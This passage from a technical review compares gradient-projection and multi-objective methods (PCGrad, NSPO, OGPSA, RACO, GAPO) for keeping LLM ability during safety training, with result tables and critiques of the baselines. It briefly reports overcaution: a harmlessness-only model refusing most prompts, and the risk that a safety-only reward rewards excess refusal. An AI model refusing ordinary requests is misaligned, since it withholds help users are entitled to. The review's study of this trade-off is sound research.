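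PCGrad, which removes the opposing parts of two gradients, preserved more ability than training a random quarter of the heads did. With PCGrad and all heads trained, Llama scored 59.7 on ability and 89.8 on safety. Using PCGrad and training only the low-conflict heads raised ability to 64.8 with almost no change in safety. On Qwen and Mistral, PCGrad with all heads trained preserved ability, but safety was lower than with ordinary training, by 12 points on Qwen and 14 on Mistral.

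Mistral's MMLU accuracy rose from 47.0% before safety training to 53.1% after safety training with PCGrad. Projection can at most stop a small safety step from harming ability, so the gain probably came from the ability gradient that PCGrad adds to each update. Cai and colleagues computed that gradient from their MMLU questions, so in effect the model also trained on ability data. Ordinary training on the same questions and safety data would show how much projection contributed, but the study includes no such run at any weighting of the two. Its results therefore don't show that either PCGrad or CAST beats tuned scalarization.

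### Null-space projection

Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO) allows safety training to change every layer, but only in directions that ordinary tasks hardly use. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply it during reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The projection works as follows:

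1. Run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks through the original model. For each layer, record the inputs as the columns of a matrix K.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these inputs have almost no size.
3. Project every safety update onto those directions.

If W is the layer's weight matrix, the columns of K are the recorded inputs, and an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's outputs for those inputs don't change. Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is always zero on ordinary tasks but not on harmful requests. NSPO would freeze w₁ and train only w₂. WSR-Tune does the reverse during later fine-tuning, freezing the combinations of weights that harmful requests use most. NSPO's guarantee covers only the recorded inputs, and it is approximate because real inputs have a small component in every direction.

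The table gives results for two chat models. The first two rows are harmful-response rates.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| General knowledge | 63.8% | 63.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| School arithmetic | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
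| Instruction following | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 94.3% |

Both models became much safer and lost almost no ability, which would be hard to achieve if the two goals strongly conflicted. The reward measured only safety, so a model could have earned it by refusing too many requests. The instruction-following scores show that the models didn't refuse everything, but none of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison tests whether they refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

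An ablation gives better evidence that the projection itself helped. NSPO did well on both safety and ability, while the same reinforcement learning without the projection made the models safe but considerably less able. A KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to the original's, preserved ability but lost much of the safety gain.

The KL penalty is a second term with its own weight, so this ablation comes close to a comparison with scalarization. However, Niu and colleagues show results for only one penalty strength, and they give its weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. They also trained models with DPO on an equal mixture of helpfulness and safety labels, without varying the proportions. Those labels compare answers to mostly safety-related prompts, so they would do little to preserve mathematics or coding ability. A range of penalties, or of mixtures that include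 mathematics and code, would be a fairer test.

NSPO also didn't eliminate the trade-off. As the researchers increased the number of ordinary examples from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more ability but became less safe. More examples leave fewer unused directions for safety training. Ordinary tasks and safety therefore seem to share some directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues found for weight changes.

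### Orthogonal projection

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect directions in weight space instead. Their method is orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It uses two small reference sets, one of helpful answers and one about truthfulness, with about 200 examples each:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each reference set.
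2. Adjust the two gradients so that they are perpendicular and have length 1. Call them u₁ and u₂.
3. Replace the safety gradient g with g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂, and use the result to update the model.
4. Recompute u₁ and u₂ every 5 steps during DPO, or every 30 steps during supervised training.

A small step of this kind leaves both reference losses almost unchanged. Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA also removes the part of a safety update that would have improved the reference tasks. If u₁ is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, so safety training would also help ability. PCGrad would leave this gradient unchanged, while OGPSA would cut it to (0, 0.8). We therefore can't infer from OGPSA's success that the gradients conflicted, and Sun and colleagues leave measuring conflict to future work.

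The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 7B after supervised safety training followed by DPO. Higher scores are better on every test. Replay here means adding 10,000 general examples to the 10,000 safety examples.

| Test | Before | Safety training | With replay | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Safety, WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
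| Precise instruction following | 64.3 | 51.9 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

OGPSA restored nearly all of the lost instruction following and kept the model about as safe. It was less successful on Llama 3.1 8B, where instruction following rose from 43.3 to 57.7, still below the original 67.3, and the WildChat safety score fell from 59.4 to 45.8.

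The headline measure makes OGPSA's improvement on Qwen look broader than it was. It averages the percentage change from the original model over ten benchmarks, and OGPSA raised it from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that gain come from the short factual questions, where accuracy rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The original model scored only 3.3% on these questions, so a difference of a few correct answers in a hundred produces a very large percentage change. The gain in instruction following is more convincing.

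Two ablations suggest that the choice of directions matters. In DPO training, protecting only the helpfulness direction gave 1.9% accuracy on the factual questions, while protecting only the truthfulness direction gave 3.2%. The directions also changed during training. Computing them only once gave 1.5% accuracy, no better than no protection, while recomputing them every five steps gave 3.4%. Springer and colleagues' argument about fine-tuning requires the sensitive directions for safety to change in this way, and the directions for another ability seem to do so here.

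Refreshing the directions more often also made the model safer, which is harder to explain by projection alone. The StrongREJECT score rose from 63.6 with ordinary DPO to 80.6 with a refresh every two steps. Removing part of the safety gradient should make the safety loss fall more slowly, at least for small steps, so OGPSA may have changed something else about the training, such as how far the weights moved in total.

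### Whether the alignment tax is forgetting

Sun and colleagues originally argued that the alignment tax arises mainly from forgetting, because safety training comes after the training that produced the model's other skills. They later revised the paper to describe forgetting as one of several sources. Forgetting is a plausible explanation because safety training usually contains few examples of mathematics, coding or precise instructions, and learning to refuse some requests does not conflict with being able to write a correct proof.

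But their account of forgetting includes "conflicting objectives" as a cause, so it doesn't separate the two explanations. OGPSA's success doesn't separate them either, because blocking changes along ability directions would help under either one.

The replay results are more useful, but mixed. If the model had only forgotten its abilities, replay should have restored them without reducing safety. Replay restored the factual answers but only part of the instruction following, and it lowered safety on StrongREJECT by 22 points. This seems to point to a conflict between safety training and instruction tuning. However, the researchers tried only one mixture, half general data and half safety data. The general data came from a single set of preference examples, and some of its answers may have encouraged compliance with borderline requests.

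Other mixtures do much better. In the Tülu 3 ablation, including safety data in a broad instruction-tuning mixture hardly affected other scores. A developer could test the explanations by varying both the share and the kind of general data. Without such a sweep, comparing OGPSA with replay does not show how OGPSA compares with well-tuned scalarization. Shorter training time is a separate reason to prefer OGPSA, since supervised training took just under three hours with it and just over four with replay.

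### Training on both objectives at once

The remaining methods keep helpfulness and harmlessness in training together and change how their gradients combine. RACO, the method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, applies a modified version of CAGrad to DPO. The developer chooses a weight for each objective, and each step works as follows:

1. Compute a separate DPO gradient for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and add them using the chosen weights.
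2. Use CAGrad to find correction weights that favor the objective making less progress.
3. Reduce any correction weight that exceeds the developer's weight for that objective.
4. Add the corrected mixture to the weighted sum, with its length set to c times that of the sum.

If the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7, RACO reduces the 0.7 to 0.2. The second objective's share of the correction then falls from 70% to 40%, which prevents the correction from overriding the developer's priorities.

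The convergence proof weakens the case that RACO should find better solutions than scalarization. It shows that RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero, and scalarization with the same weights also stops at such points. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches. Even so, any advantage has to come from the path training takes, a different stopping point, or faster progress in a limited number of steps. RACO's updates can be up to 1 + c times as long as scalarization's, which could itself speed up training unless the optimizer rescales them.

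On BeaverTails, the researchers compared RACO with scalarization, in the form of plain weighted DPO, using Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters. They tested five weightings, from 0.2 to 0.8 on helpfulness, and report that RACO gave the better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Testing five weightings is fairer than testing one, but they also tuned RACO's parameter c for each type of model, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8. They describe no similar tuning of the baseline, such as the careful search over learning rates that Xin and colleagues' results suggest is needed.

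In a separate test, GPT-5.1 compared answers, giving priority to harmlessness, and the results were less consistent. With equal weights, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons against weighted DPO and another baseline, depending on the model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which is too few to distinguish a 55% win rate from chance.

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead change the lengths of the gradients to correct MGDA's tendency to favor the objective with the smallest gradient. In the main version, they divide each gradient by its length and then apply MGDA. To save memory, they use only the gradients of the last layer.

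With two objectives, this version of GAPO no longer adjusts for conflict between them. MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients, and because GAPO normalizes both gradients to length 1, that average weights them equally whatever the angle between them. If the helpfulness gradient is three times as long as the harmlessness gradient before normalization, the result has the same direction as ordinary scalarization with weights of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness.

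The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table gives average scores from those reward and cost models on held-out prompts, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher is safer.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
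| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

GAPO improved both scores and did slightly better than plain MGDA on each. Training on harmlessness alone made the model refuse most prompts, which shows how strongly the two objectives can conflict. Because the same models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, GAPO may have learned some of their quirks. GPT-4o also judged GAPO's answers better than Safe RLHF's on a separate set of prompts.

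Li and colleagues compared scalarization, an ordinary weighted sum of rewards, with another version of their method, P-GAPO, which multiplies the normalized gradients by the developer's weights and adds them. They tested only four weightings, which is a coarse search. P-GAPO generally did better when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and the ordinary sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO is itself a weighted sum whose weights change with the gradients' lengths, so its advantage at balanced weights is evidence that differences in gradient size mattered, as they did in Janus-Pro. It is not evidence that the method resolved conflicts between gradients pointing in opposing directions.
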